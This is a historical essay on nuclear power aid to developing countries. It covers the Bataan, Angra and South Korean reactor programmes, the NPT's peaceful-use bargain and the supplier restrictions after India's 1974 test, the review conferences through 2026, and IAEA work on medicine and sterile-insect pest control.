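The site is at Napot Point on the Bataan peninsula, west of Manila. By the usual account, Westinghouse first submitted a proposal with little detail, offering two reactors of about 620 MW each for roughly $500 million. General Electric had made a more detailed offer of around $700 million. President Ferdinand Marcos, who ruled by martial law, chose Westinghouse in 1974. Within a year, Westinghouse's price for the two reactors had risen to about $1.2 billion, and the government settled for one.

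Kats (1986) reports in *Importing Insolvence* that the cost of this single reactor then rose from $1 billion to $2.1 billion. A kilowatt of capacity would have cost about $400 under the first offer but ended up costing about $3,400. American consumer prices roughly doubled over the same period, so the real increase was about fourfold. Delay and safety changes caused part of the increase. Marcos stopped work in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and an inquiry demanded modifications.

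Foreign lenders provided most of the money, including $644 million in financing from Eximbank. Kats estimates that each year of delay added about $130 million to the final cost. The plant was finished in 1985, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL targets 2026 to start accepting nuclear energy project proposals*.

The reactor was also large for its grid. The IAEA's survey forecast that Luzon would have about 3,400 MW of capacity at the end of 1979, and the reactor's 620 MW was 18 per cent of that. If demand had grown as fast as the survey predicted, the reactor would have met the one-tenth rule in about 1986. Communist guerrillas also repeatedly cut the power lines between the plant and the grid.

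Westinghouse had paid large commissions to companies belonging to Herminio Disini, a friend of Marcos. The company said these were legitimate fees, but the Philippine government considered them bribes and sued in an American federal court in 1988. In 1993 a jury in New Jersey found that the government had not proved that Westinghouse bribed Marcos. The two sides settled their remaining claims in 1995 for about $100 million, less than a twentieth of the plant's cost.

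Philippine courts were harsher on Disini. In 2012 an anti-corruption court ordered him to hand over about $50 million in commissions. In 2021, after his death, the Supreme Court found the evidence for that exact sum inadequate, but it upheld the finding against him and awarded the state about 1 billion pesos (some $20 million) in damages. These rulings are compatible with the American verdict because a middleman can profit corruptly from a president's friendship without anyone proving that the president took a bribe.

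Corazon Aquino promised during her presidential campaign not to operate the plant. Her government repeated this informally in March 1986, a month after a popular uprising removed Marcos and a month before the Chernobyl disaster. Chernobyl therefore strengthened a decision the new government had already largely made. The safety concerns Kats lists include a nearby earthquake belt and an active volcano within 30 miles.

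The Philippines owed the $2.1 billion whether or not the reactor ran, so the economic case for running it depended on how much fuel it would save. At a load factor of 65 per cent, the plant would have replaced about 5.3 million barrels of oil a year, worth $80 million at the early 1986 price of around $15 a barrel, before the cost of nuclear fuel, staff and repairs. This saving was modest given the risk of an accident near Manila, so the decision not to run the plant was defensible. But the government did not build enough other plants to replace Bataan, and in 1992 and 1993 power cuts of eight hours or more a day crippled businesses on Luzon.

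The Philippines kept paying for the Bataan nuclear plant until 2007, according to Asian Journal's *Bataan nuclear plant's future hinges on new independent regulator*. By then it had been making payments on an idle reactor for 21 years.

Governments have considered reviving the plant ever since, but more than forty years after its completion it has never held fuel. According to the government think tank PIDS, South Korea once offered to do the work for about $1 billion, while a Russian assessment implied that it would be very costly and perhaps not worthwhile. In October 2024 the state company Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power agreed to carry out a feasibility study. The Philippine Star (2025) reported that the energy department expected the results in February 2026. In May 2026 the department signed an agreement with the National Power Corporation and a private company for a preliminary study of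 possible nuclear sites, including Bataan, according to Power Philippines' *DOE, Napocor, AboitizPower explore nuclear site feasibility covering BNPP, other areas* (2026).

### Brazil's eight reactors

Brazil's plans were much larger. Angra 1, the Westinghouse reactor it had ordered in the early 1970s, was rated at 626 MW. In June 1975 the military government signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight more, of about 1,250 MW each. Brazil had come to doubt that the United States would reliably supply fuel, and the Germans offered the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, which American companies could not. Joint companies would build the reactors, explore for uranium and make the fuel. Brazil hoped to be independent of foreign suppliers in about 15 years.

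By 1977 the Brazilian government planned to have 10,000 MW of nuclear capacity in 1990 and 75,000 MW in 2000, when reactors would produce more electricity than all the country's dams. In 2000 Brazil had two reactors. Angra 1 had first supplied the grid in 1982 and entered commercial operation in 1985. Angra 2, the first of the German units, joined the grid in July 2000 after more than 24 years of construction.

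The trouble began at Angra 2, where, according to Kats, the builders had to spend two years and $326 million sinking 88 new foundation piles and strengthening 202 old ones. By the end of 1984, the programme had also lost 31 of the 61 nuclear engineers who had completed their two compulsory years. Training each of the 61 had reportedly cost $400,000. The German enrichment process never worked on a commercial scale, and Brazil later enriched uranium with centrifuges that its navy had developed.

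Kats puts the cost of Angra 1 at $1.8 billion, more than five times the original $320 million. Its owner, the state utility Furnas, owed $5.5 billion at the end of 1983, which Kats equates to almost a tenth of Brazil's foreign debt. The comparison exaggerates the damage done by reactors, because Furnas also owned large dams and transmission lines, and less than half of its debt was foreign. Still, Furnas expected yearly payments on the foreign debt to rise from $300 million in 1985 to $443 million by 1988. In September 1985 the new civilian government indefinitely postponed Angra 3 and two further reactors.

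Angra 3 remains unfinished. Much of its equipment has been in storage since the 1980s, and the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* lists its construction as suspended. Brazil has therefore completed one of the eight German reactors. The country's two working units have a combined capacity of 1,884 MW and supply 2.3 per cent of its electricity, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Status 2024*.

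The engineers eventually built a good power station. From 2012 to 2022, Angra 2 was available to generate an average of 86 per cent of its full output. But hydropower was a cheaper choice for Brazil throughout. Itaipu, the dam it built with Paraguay in the same period, now has about eleven times the capacity of Angra 2.

Other buyers also lost heavily. Iran had planned 23,000 MW of nuclear capacity and was building two West German reactors when the revolution came. Work stopped in 1979 with the units 50 and 80 per cent complete. Fereidun Fesharaki, who had chaired an Iranian commission on nuclear power, put the cost of the country's mistakes at $3 billion or more and blamed a lack of information about the economics of reactors. Another commission member complained that suppliers had quoted low prices at first and much higher ones only at the end of negotiations, when it was politically difficult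 to withdraw. In Argentina, the atomic energy commission owed foreign creditors $1.8 billion by 1985. Work on Atucha 2, the country's third reactor, had begun in 1981, but the reactor did not reach the grid until 2014.

### South Korea

South Korea started out poorer than most of the countries that failed. The IAEA survey put its 1972 output per head at about $310, compared with $275 on Luzon, $440 in Turkey, $730 in Mexico and $1,200 in Argentina. But its economy was growing much faster, and the survey forecast that only Singapore's would grow more quickly over the rest of the 1970s.

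This growth solved the problem of grid size. Kori 1, a Westinghouse reactor of just under 600 MW, joined the grid in 1977, when the country had slightly less than 6,000 MW of capacity, so it roughly met the one-tenth rule. Capacity then grew to about 9,400 MW in 1980 and 21,000 MW in 1990, well above the survey's forecast. When the utility connected its first 1,000 MW unit in 1985, the grid could carry it comfortably.

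South Korea's early reactors only partly fit the common explanation that the country succeeded by repeating one design. The first nine came from American, Canadian and French suppliers. However, the utility bought most of its large units in pairs, and four of the six built in the 1980s had the same basic Westinghouse design. Fuller standardisation came later. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Reactors in South Korea* lists one Korean model, the OPR-1000, at four units that started up between 2010 and 2015.

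Korean companies took over the work in stages. Foreign suppliers delivered the first three reactors as complete plants. From Kori 3 onwards, the utility managed the projects itself and gave more contracts to local firms. Their share of the equipment rose from less than a tenth at Kori 1 to about three quarters in the reactors the utility ordered in 1987. As part of that order, the American company Combustion Engineering agreed to transfer its design technology. IAEA's *Korea, Republic of* lists a Canadian and a Korean company as suppliers of Wolsong 4, a reactor from the 1990s, and only Korean companies for the newest units. Korean companies were able to take over the work because the country was also building the steelworks, shipyards and heavy engineering firms that could make such parts.

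South Korea's state-owned utility borrowed heavily abroad with government backing. In 1985 the country's foreign debt was about $47 billion, close to Argentina's $50 billion. But South Korea exported about $30 billion of goods that year and Argentina about $8 billion, so South Korea could manage the kind of loan that was a crisis for Argentina.

Kats attributes the relative success of nuclear power in South Korea and Taiwan to central control, fairly advanced industry and a lack of other domestic sources of electricity. The last two explanations are convincing. Central control explains less, since Marcos and the Brazilian generals had plenty of it too. In their countries it let a few people commit billions of dollars without having to defend the figures in public.

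By the late 1980s reactors supplied about half of South Korea's electricity. This showed that a poor country could obtain what Eisenhower had described, within about 35 years of his speech. Taiwan, which the IAEA had not surveyed, did much the same with six reactors. But both had been industrialising rapidly for well over a decade before their first power reactors started up, using electricity from coal, oil and dams. Nuclear power therefore cannot have started their growth, but it helped them continue growing with less imported oil.

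Fast growth was not always enough. Singapore grew as quickly as South Korea, but its grid was too small and it built no reactors. Bangladesh and Jamaica had neither fast growth nor a large enough grid, so they could copy little from South Korea. Even in South Korea, nuclear power's advantage over other fuels was not overwhelming. According to Kats, by 1986 the government was cutting its investment in nuclear power to concentrate on coal.

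## Fuel cut-offs, treaty promises and the programme's legitimacy

In the 1950s, help with nuclear energy was a favour that suppliers could withhold. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty made peaceful nuclear cooperation something developing countries could claim as a right. By 1978, suppliers had tightened their terms, and India and Pakistan, two of the first buyers, were struggling to keep their plants supplied.

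### From an offer to a right

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It gives special status to the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for giving up their weapons.

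This was a lot to ask of the other countries, and in 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for an acceptable balance of obligations between the two groups. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) treats peaceful nuclear energy as a main part of that balance. Shaker took part in the negotiations in Egypt's delegation.

American documents collected in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) show how the offer of peaceful nuclear technology entered the treaty. In April 1967 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, warned that non-nuclear countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status" and proposed, among other remedies, assuring them of access to peaceful technology. The United States wanted to leave a separate article on peaceful uses out of the superpowers' joint draft that August and offer it later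 as a concession, but Soviet negotiators persuaded the Americans to include it at once.

Mexico tried to strengthen the article the following month. Its draft, which the US mission in Geneva telegraphed to the State Department, gave countries able to help "the duty to contribute, according to their ability" to nuclear energy, especially in non-nuclear countries. Both superpowers refused to accept a duty but agreed to a Nigerian suggestion that they should "facilitate" peaceful development.

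The result was Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Under its first paragraph, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in line with the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. Under the second, all members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members in a position to do so "shall also co-operate in contributing" to nuclear energy in member states without nuclear weapons, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

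The word "shall" makes this a legal obligation, which Eisenhower's 1953 offer was not. In one respect the final article was also broader than Mexico's draft, because it covered the exchange of equipment and materials as well as information. But the obligation is to cooperate, and no supplier has to sell a particular reactor to a particular country. The article is not much more definite than Eisenhower's offer, since it sets no quantities, prices or loan terms and creates no body to decide whether an exchange is as full as possible. A supplier's refusal of all peaceful cooperation with a law-abiding member would be hard to defend under the article, but merely quoting an unaffordable price would not breach it.

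Article IV also left open which technologies the right covered. Pandey (2026) points out in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* that the article neither mentions nor prohibits uranium enrichment. The same uncertainty applies to reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel. Either technology can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. According to Burr, the American government said publicly that even reprocessing was compatible with peaceful use under safeguards, while it worked with European allies to keep centrifuge technology for enrichment secret.

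### Nuclear explosions at a low price

The treaty's most specific promise of benefits, in Article V, concerned peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers in both superpowers thought that nuclear explosives could dig canals and harbours or release gas from rock. The same devices could be used as bombs, so the treaty forbids non-nuclear members to have them. In return, these members would receive the benefits of such explosions without discrimination. The charge for the explosives would be "as low as possible" and exclude the cost of research and development. Article IV offered no comparable terms for reactors or fuel.

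This did not satisfy Argentina or Brazil. According to a Mexican report of June 1968, described in Rodriguez's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*, both countries saw value in the treaty but refused to support it while it banned them from carrying out their own peaceful nuclear explosions. They joined only in the 1990s.

Negotiations on a special agreement to supply the explosions were supposed to start as soon as possible after the treaty took effect. In *General and complete disarmament* (United Nations, 1974), Mexico was still reminding other governments of what the superpowers had said on the subject in May 1968. No agreement followed, and no country ever received an explosion under Article V. Burr calls the article "virtually a dead letter", mainly because the American government regarded the devices as weapons, with the same health and safety risks.

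Developing countries lost little by this. The United States gave up its own experiments with peaceful nuclear explosions in the 1970s, after they proved expensive and left the gas they were meant to release radioactive. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred such explosions on its own territory, and some caused lasting contamination.

### The United States stops taking orders, 1974

The United States was still by far the largest seller of enriched uranium when the AEC changed its contract terms in 1973. A customer now had to sign at least eight years before the first delivery, commit to fixed quantities for ten years and pay part of the price in advance. These terms suited a large utility with a firm construction programme, but a developing country might have to order fuel before it knew whether it could borrow the money for the reactor.

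After the oil shock, utilities hurried to sign enrichment contracts before a mid-1974 deadline, and the AEC ran out of capacity to sell. In July it stopped signing new contracts. It also classed its contracts for about 45 foreign reactors as conditional, so their owners no longer had a firm promise of fuel. Two of these reactors were planned for Angra in Brazil, and the loss of that promise was a large part of why Brazil turned to West Germany the following year.

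The timing was also awkward because President Richard Nixon had offered power reactors to both Egypt and Israel in June 1974, though neither country got one.

The halt came six weeks after India's first nuclear explosion, but its causes were commercial. It was short-sighted, since utilities soon cancelled many of the reactors they had ordered, and by the end of the decade the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. Governments planning reactors in 1974 could not have known this, but they had learned that the dominant supplier could change the status of an existing contract without their consent.

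### India's test and the suppliers' new rules

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that India had built with Canadian help and American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement gave inspectors the right to check. India said it had kept its promise because the explosion was peaceful. It could point to Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers had treated peaceful explosions as a benefit.

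This argument was weaker than it looked, because India had fair warning. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would suspend cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied facilities or material for any explosion. Gandhi did not accept Canada's reading of the agreement.

The test confirmed the suppliers' worst fear about Atoms for Peace, because a country had used a research reactor provided as aid to make an explosive. Meanwhile, West Germany was about to sell sensitive enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, and France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea.

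Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting privately in London in 1975. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 15 members, none of them a developing country, by the time it published common rules in January 1978. Members agreed to export listed items only under IAEA safeguards and only to buyers who promised not to use them in any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes. They also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

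The United States went further when President Jimmy Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978. After a transition period of 18 to 24 months, the United States would export reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, including plants they had built without foreign help. Buyers also needed American consent to reprocess fuel that the United States had supplied. The act required the president to renegotiate existing agreements to include these terms.

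In the same law, Congress also declared that the United States should be a reliable supplier and asked the president to seek an international fuel authority that would guarantee supplies to countries that obeyed the rules. The restrictions took effect on schedule, but the fuel authority was never created.

### Tarapur's fuel

The hardest case under the new act was Tarapur, the American-built station near Bombay. In an agreement of August 1963, the United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed for 30 years, and India promised to use no other enriched fuel there. India therefore believed it had bought a lifetime supply along with the reactors. It accepted safeguards at Tarapur but refused them at its other plants, where the 1978 act now required them too.

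American deliveries became slower and less certain after the test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent body that had taken over export licensing from the AEC, split two to two over a shipment in April 1978, and Carter authorised it himself. In May 1980 the commission unanimously refused licences for another 38 tonnes of fuel because India did not meet the new conditions. Carter overruled it the next month. Congress could block the shipment only if both houses opposed it. The House of Representatives voted against it by 298 to 98, but the Senate sided with Carter by 48 to 46.

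The fuel supply of a power station serving Bombay had come to depend on two votes in the American Senate. Only part of the 38 tonnes of fuel reached India. In 1982 India and the United States settled the dispute by agreeing that France would supply the fuel under the existing safeguards. By the time the 30-year agreement ended in 1993, France too was insisting on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear plants. India later bought fuel from China and Russia.

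The dispute never closed Tarapur, but the operators sometimes ran the reactors below full power to make the fuel last. The electricity lost this way is difficult to estimate because the station also had serious technical problems. In the mid-1980s India cut each reactor's rating by about a quarter, from 210 to 160 MW. The cut was unrelated to American law and was mainly due to faults in the steam generators.

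India also lost Canada's help with building the station in Rajasthan. Indian engineers finished its second reactor, which entered commercial operation in 1981, several years late.

### KANUPP without Canada

Pakistan had done nothing to cause the crisis of 1974, but it suffered more from the response. In December 1976 Canada announced that it would make new nuclear sales only to countries that had joined the NPT or accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Pakistan refused to do either, and Canada stopped supplying fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical help to KANUPP, the reactor near Karachi that it had built and largely financed.

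KANUPP was already under IAEA safeguards, and nobody had shown that Pakistan was misusing it. Canada was asking for guarantees about other plants, especially the reprocessing plant Pakistan was buying from France. Canada was right to be suspicious, because Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had started a secret weapons programme in 1972.

Pakistani engineers kept KANUPP running by learning to make parts and fuel themselves, and they loaded their first home-made fuel in 1980. They could make the fuel partly because KANUPP, unlike Tarapur, ran on natural uranium. In the years around 1980 the reactor produced only a small fraction of its potential output, a heavy loss for a poor country still repaying the cost of the plant.

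The cut-off also made the reactor harder to inspect. While Canada supplied all the fuel, inspectors could compare the number of fuel bundles in the plant with the number delivered. Once Pakistan made its own, inspectors needed cameras and other equipment to be sure none had gone missing. In 1981 the IAEA said it could no longer give this assurance at KANUPP, and Pakistan agreed to additional measures only after long negotiations.

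### Who broke faith?

Recipients complained that suppliers had changed the rules after signing agreements. This is plainly true of Tarapur. The 1963 agreement did not require India to open its other plants to inspection, and India had planned its power supply around the agreement. Argentine officials argued more generally that developing countries could not be expected to accept safeguards on everything they might ever build unless suppliers made an equally open-ended promise of technology and fuel.

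The suppliers replied that the original bargain had rested on peaceful use, that India had broken it first, and that no exporter should have to keep fuelling the nuclear programme of a country that was making explosives. This is a good answer to India, but a less convincing one to countries that had not tested a nuclear device and now faced stricter terms because of India's actions.

Neither India nor Pakistan had joined the NPT, so their claims rested on contracts and bilateral agreements rather than Article IV. Developing countries that had joined had the best legal claim to cooperation, and many were angry that membership had brought them so little. For years suppliers had sold reactors to India, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil, all outside the treaty, on easier terms than members had to accept. These buyers had to open only their imported plants to inspection, rather than all their plants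 as members did.

The restrictions had mixed results even by the suppliers' own standard, because dependence gave them real influence only over countries that expected to gain a lot from further trade. South Korea, which had an ambitious power programme to lose, gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976 after the United States threatened its access to American reactors and loans. Pakistan had only one small reactor, which Canada had stopped supplying by the end of that year, and it went on to make bomb material in its own enrichment plant. Argentina revealed in 1983 that it too had secretly built an enrichment plant. Its officials said that American refusals to supply research reactor fuel had driven them to it, though they may also have wanted the technology for other reasons.

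American officials had anticipated this problem. In February 1957 the State Department and AEC reported that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, did not want to depend too much on the United States. Both seemed to be planning nuclear programmes that used their own or "uncontrolled" sources of material. After 1974, governments that had made such plans had good reason to think they had been right.

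### Two failed negotiations

Developing countries wanted rules that a supplier could not change on its own. In June 1980 the IAEA's board set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all members, to find ways of making nuclear supplies more predictable without helping the spread of weapons.

Delegates made some progress on practical matters, such as emergency fuel supplies and procedures for revising an agreement when circumstances changed, but they could not agree on the principles. Suppliers wanted to keep the right to stop deliveries for non-proliferation reasons, while many recipients wanted guarantees that would hold as long as they obeyed the safeguards they had originally accepted. The committee stopped work in 1987 without a settlement.

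The UN General Assembly had meanwhile called for a conference on cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. UNEP wrote its 1985 paper, on whether reactors suited developing countries, for the conference's preparatory committee. The conference met in Geneva in March and April 1987, almost ten years after it was first proposed, and ended without agreement on the principles of cooperation.

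Both failures are good evidence that suppliers and recipients disagreed about what was fair, but not of how much recipients still wanted power reactors. By 1987 oil was cheap, many developing countries were deep in debt, and the Chernobyl accident had happened the year before. Even a perfect guarantee of fuel would have been little use to a country that could not afford a reactor. The IAEA eventually opened a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan in 2019, for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. It holds enough to refuel one or two large reactors.

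### Early opposition

Legitimacy here means that the people bound by an arrangement accept it as fair. They may comply with one they consider unfair because they fear the alternative or lack the power to change it. Membership figures and voting records are therefore only indirect evidence of legitimacy. Complaints are also indirect evidence, because governments may make them to improve their bargaining position.

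Foreign hopes for nuclear power had cooled by 1957, when the State Department and AEC reported that foreign governments better understood its cost and complexity and the time it would take. The agencies still considered the promise "as great as in 1954", but warned that the programme would lose momentum unless planning led to concrete action. Their report describes growing scepticism about reactors, but it does not show that foreign governments felt cheated. The agencies believed that Atoms for Peace had made American weapons testing more acceptable abroad, although they admitted that nobody could measure the effect.

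Opposition to safeguards was more open. According to Lay, India and the Soviet bloc, supported by other neutral states, fought the first IAEA inspection system at the agency's conference in September 1960. The proposed system covered only reactors producing up to 100 MW of heat and left out reprocessing plants. India led five countries in a resolution that American officials thought would have gutted the system. The conference rejected that resolution and adopted an American-backed one by more than two to one.

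The Americans had tried to answer the charge of unfairness by offering four of their own reactors for inspection. India objected that countries dependent on imports would have to accept inspectors while the nuclear powers could keep them out of their military plants. It raised this objection while it was inviting bids for Tarapur. The vote also shows that most of the agency's members did not share India's view, or did not hold it strongly enough to oppose the United States.

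India later refused to join the NPT for similar reasons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* summarises American documents in which Indira Gandhi opposed the treaty because it would take away India's option of making nuclear weapons while China and Pakistan were its neighbours. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty. More generous help with power stations might have softened these objections but could not have resolved them.

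### Which countries complained?

India, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil and Yugoslavia led many of the protests over supply, and all five had built power reactors or were building them. This suggests that undelivered electricity was not the main grievance, since the countries that received none would otherwise have been the angriest. The five had contracts that suppliers could break and engineers who wanted the technology that suppliers were withholding. Jamaica and Ghana had no power reactors, so they had no fuel deliveries to lose.

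A weakness of this comparison is that countries with reactors also had large atomic energy commissions and experienced diplomats, so they were better placed to complain. Poorer countries may have been disappointed without saying much about it in Vienna or New York.

Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, partly in the hope of buying power reactors, but construction of its first one did not begin for more than 40 years. It stayed in the treaty, and the main complaint of its highly experienced diplomats at NPT conferences has been that Israel has nuclear weapons and remains outside the treaty.

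### The review conferences

NPT members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. They normally try to agree on a final document by consensus, so a few countries can block it. The table shows what happened at each conference.

| Year | Agreed review of the treaty | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, especially a ban on nuclear tests |
| 1985 | Yes | |
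| 1990 | No | Disarmament, especially a test ban |
| 1995 | No, but members extended the treaty | Disarmament |
| 2000 | Yes | |
| 2005 | No | Disarmament, the Middle East and Iran |
| 2010 | Yes | |
| 2015 | No | A zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

Seven of the eleven NPT review conferences failed to agree on a review, and undelivered nuclear power was not the main obstacle at any of the seven. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* notes that delegates in 1990 discussed peaceful uses at length but disagreed over disarmament, the test ban and the lack of promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states.

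Delegates argued about peaceful uses, particularly in 1980, when the American act was new. But they could usually settle the arguments with wording that repeated the right to nuclear energy without committing anyone to pay for a reactor. Their agreement does not prove that developing countries were satisfied.

### Permanent extension in 1995

The NPT originally had a 25-year term, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. This was the best chance dissatisfied countries ever had to demand more. On 11 May they made the treaty permanent without a vote. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the conference, 174 of the 179 members took part in the decision.

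Most statements in the conference's discussion of how the treaty was working dealt with disarmament. No country attacked the exchange of peaceful nuclear benefits on which the treaty partly rests, as the Acronym Institute also reported. Some small island states were instead worried about the nuclear industry itself. Few developing countries had nuclear electricity by then, so most of those that accepted the treaty's permanent extension had never received any from the bargain.

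The decision to extend the treaty indefinitely is strong evidence against a collapse of legitimacy, but it does not prove that everyone thought the treaty fair. The United States and its allies had lobbied hard for it, and a majority already supported it, so a country that preferred a limited term had little to gain by forcing a vote. Non-nuclear members could also accept permanence because it came with political commitments on disarmament, a test ban and the Middle East. Many have since complained that the nuclear powers did not keep their commitments.

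Membership figures support the same conclusion. The treaty had 91 members at its first review conference in 1975, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, and now has 191. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Non-nuclear countries have a strong reason to stay that is unrelated to electricity, since the treaty reduces the risk that their neighbours will build bombs.

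The growth of the IAEA is also ambiguous, because the agency could grow while the original offer of electricity went unfulfilled. Its membership has risen from 110 in 1980 to about 180, and many developing countries value its help with medicine and farming. But Fischer observed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well, and gave it more to do when things went wrong. Its safety responsibilities expanded after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and its inspection powers expanded after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991.

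### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row to fail. Iran was the immediate cause. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and gone to war with Iran again in February 2026. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above what power reactors need, and the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations.

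*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the eight-page text forward for adoption. He told delegates, "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy" (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

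An attempt to save the proposals for improving the review process also failed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this to opposition from Russia, China and Iran. The next conference is due in 2031.

The dispute with Iran was partly about Article IV. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), Iran's Foreign Ministry claimed a right to every stage of making nuclear fuel and accused some states of trying to "demonise" parts of that right. According to Pandey, the American position is that the right depends on obeying the bans on weapons. Many developing countries interpret the article as Iran does but have no interest in enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, told the conference that every state had a right to develop the full fuel cycle.

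The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) also shows what these countries now resent. It criticises "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and export control groups that exclude them. It also objects to nuclear-weapon states helping countries outside the treaty. A clear example came in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for safeguards on all nuclear activities. India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, could now import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying out of the NPT.

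The statement calls for more money for the IAEA's technical cooperation and opposes new conditions on small reactors. Its 21 paragraphs contain no complaint that a promised power station was never delivered. Other non-nuclear countries concentrated on disarmament. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa joined Ireland and New Zealand in criticising the nuclear powers as inflexible, after those powers had worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft.

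There is therefore little evidence that the shortfall in electricity itself damaged the programme's legitimacy. Slow disarmament and unequal rules have caused far more of the recorded anger. The shortfall probably made both harder to accept, because a country that had received cheap nuclear power would have had more reason to tolerate export controls and a closed group of nuclear-weapon states. None of the government records cited here show a country rejecting the arrangement because it had not received a reactor, but some developing countries may have stopped expecting one.

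## Medicine, farming and other uses of radiation

In his speech, Eisenhower also promised that experts would apply atomic energy to agriculture and medicine. Countries can benefit from these uses without having a reactor, because their hospitals and laboratories can import radioactive sources or produce radiation electrically. A small grid is therefore much less of an obstacle than it is for nuclear power, and a project usually costs thousands or millions of dollars instead of hundreds of millions.

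### Small projects in place of power stations

The IAEA took up this work partly because its original tasks, such as distributing nuclear fuel, had stalled. As Fischer recalls, the agency turned to technical assistance for developing countries and to isotopes and radiation, neither of which its statute mentions by name. It now calls this aid technical cooperation and provides training, equipment and expert advice.

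The agency still helped countries plan for nuclear power. Nearly 1,200 people from 55 developing countries had taken its courses on the subject by the end of 1982, according to the IAEA's *Review of the Agency's Activities* (1984). But it had advised several governments to postpone their first reactor. Most of its aid went to what Fischer calls "diverse and relatively small" projects using isotopes and radiation. Wars, accidents and changes of political mood seldom disturbed these projects.

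Member states gave at most about $1 million for such work in 1960. In 2024 the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund was €96 million, according to the IAEA, and members paid 95 per cent of it. After inflation, their payments were roughly nine times as much as in 1960. With donations for particular projects, the programme had €135.4 million in 2024 and supported 151 countries and territories, the IAEA reports, an average of about €900,000 each. Health and nutrition received the most money, followed by food and agriculture. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that these were again among the largest fields of spending in 2025.

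Payments to the fund are still voluntary. The agency sets each member a share, but 50 of the 177 members paid nothing in 2024 and another 16 paid only part. Payments reached 99.6 per cent of the target in 2025, yet total new resources for the programme fell, as did new donations made outside the fund. The main negotiating group of developing countries, the G-77 and China (2026), complained that such donations "cannot be a reliable source of funding". They also pointed out that the agency's other activities are better funded. But in June 2026 the EU expressed alarm at the director general's warning that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August.

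### Sterile insects

Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, worked out how to control screwworms by releasing sterile ones. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle and other animals. Workers rear the flies in a factory and expose the pupae to radiation, which ruins their reproductive cells but leaves the adults able to fly and mate. Aircraft then scatter the flies over the infested area. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that do not hatch, and since screwworm females normally mate only once, she leaves no offspring.

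Suppose there are N wild insects and S sterile ones, and the wild population would otherwise multiply by R in each generation. If the sterile insects compete equally for mates, the next generation will be:

R × N × N / (N + S)

The table starts with a million wild insects, whose numbers would increase fivefold without control. It compares releasing nine million sterile insects in every generation with using an insecticide that kills 90 per cent of each generation.

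| Generation | Wild insects left, sterile releases | Wild insects left, insecticide |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 62,500 |
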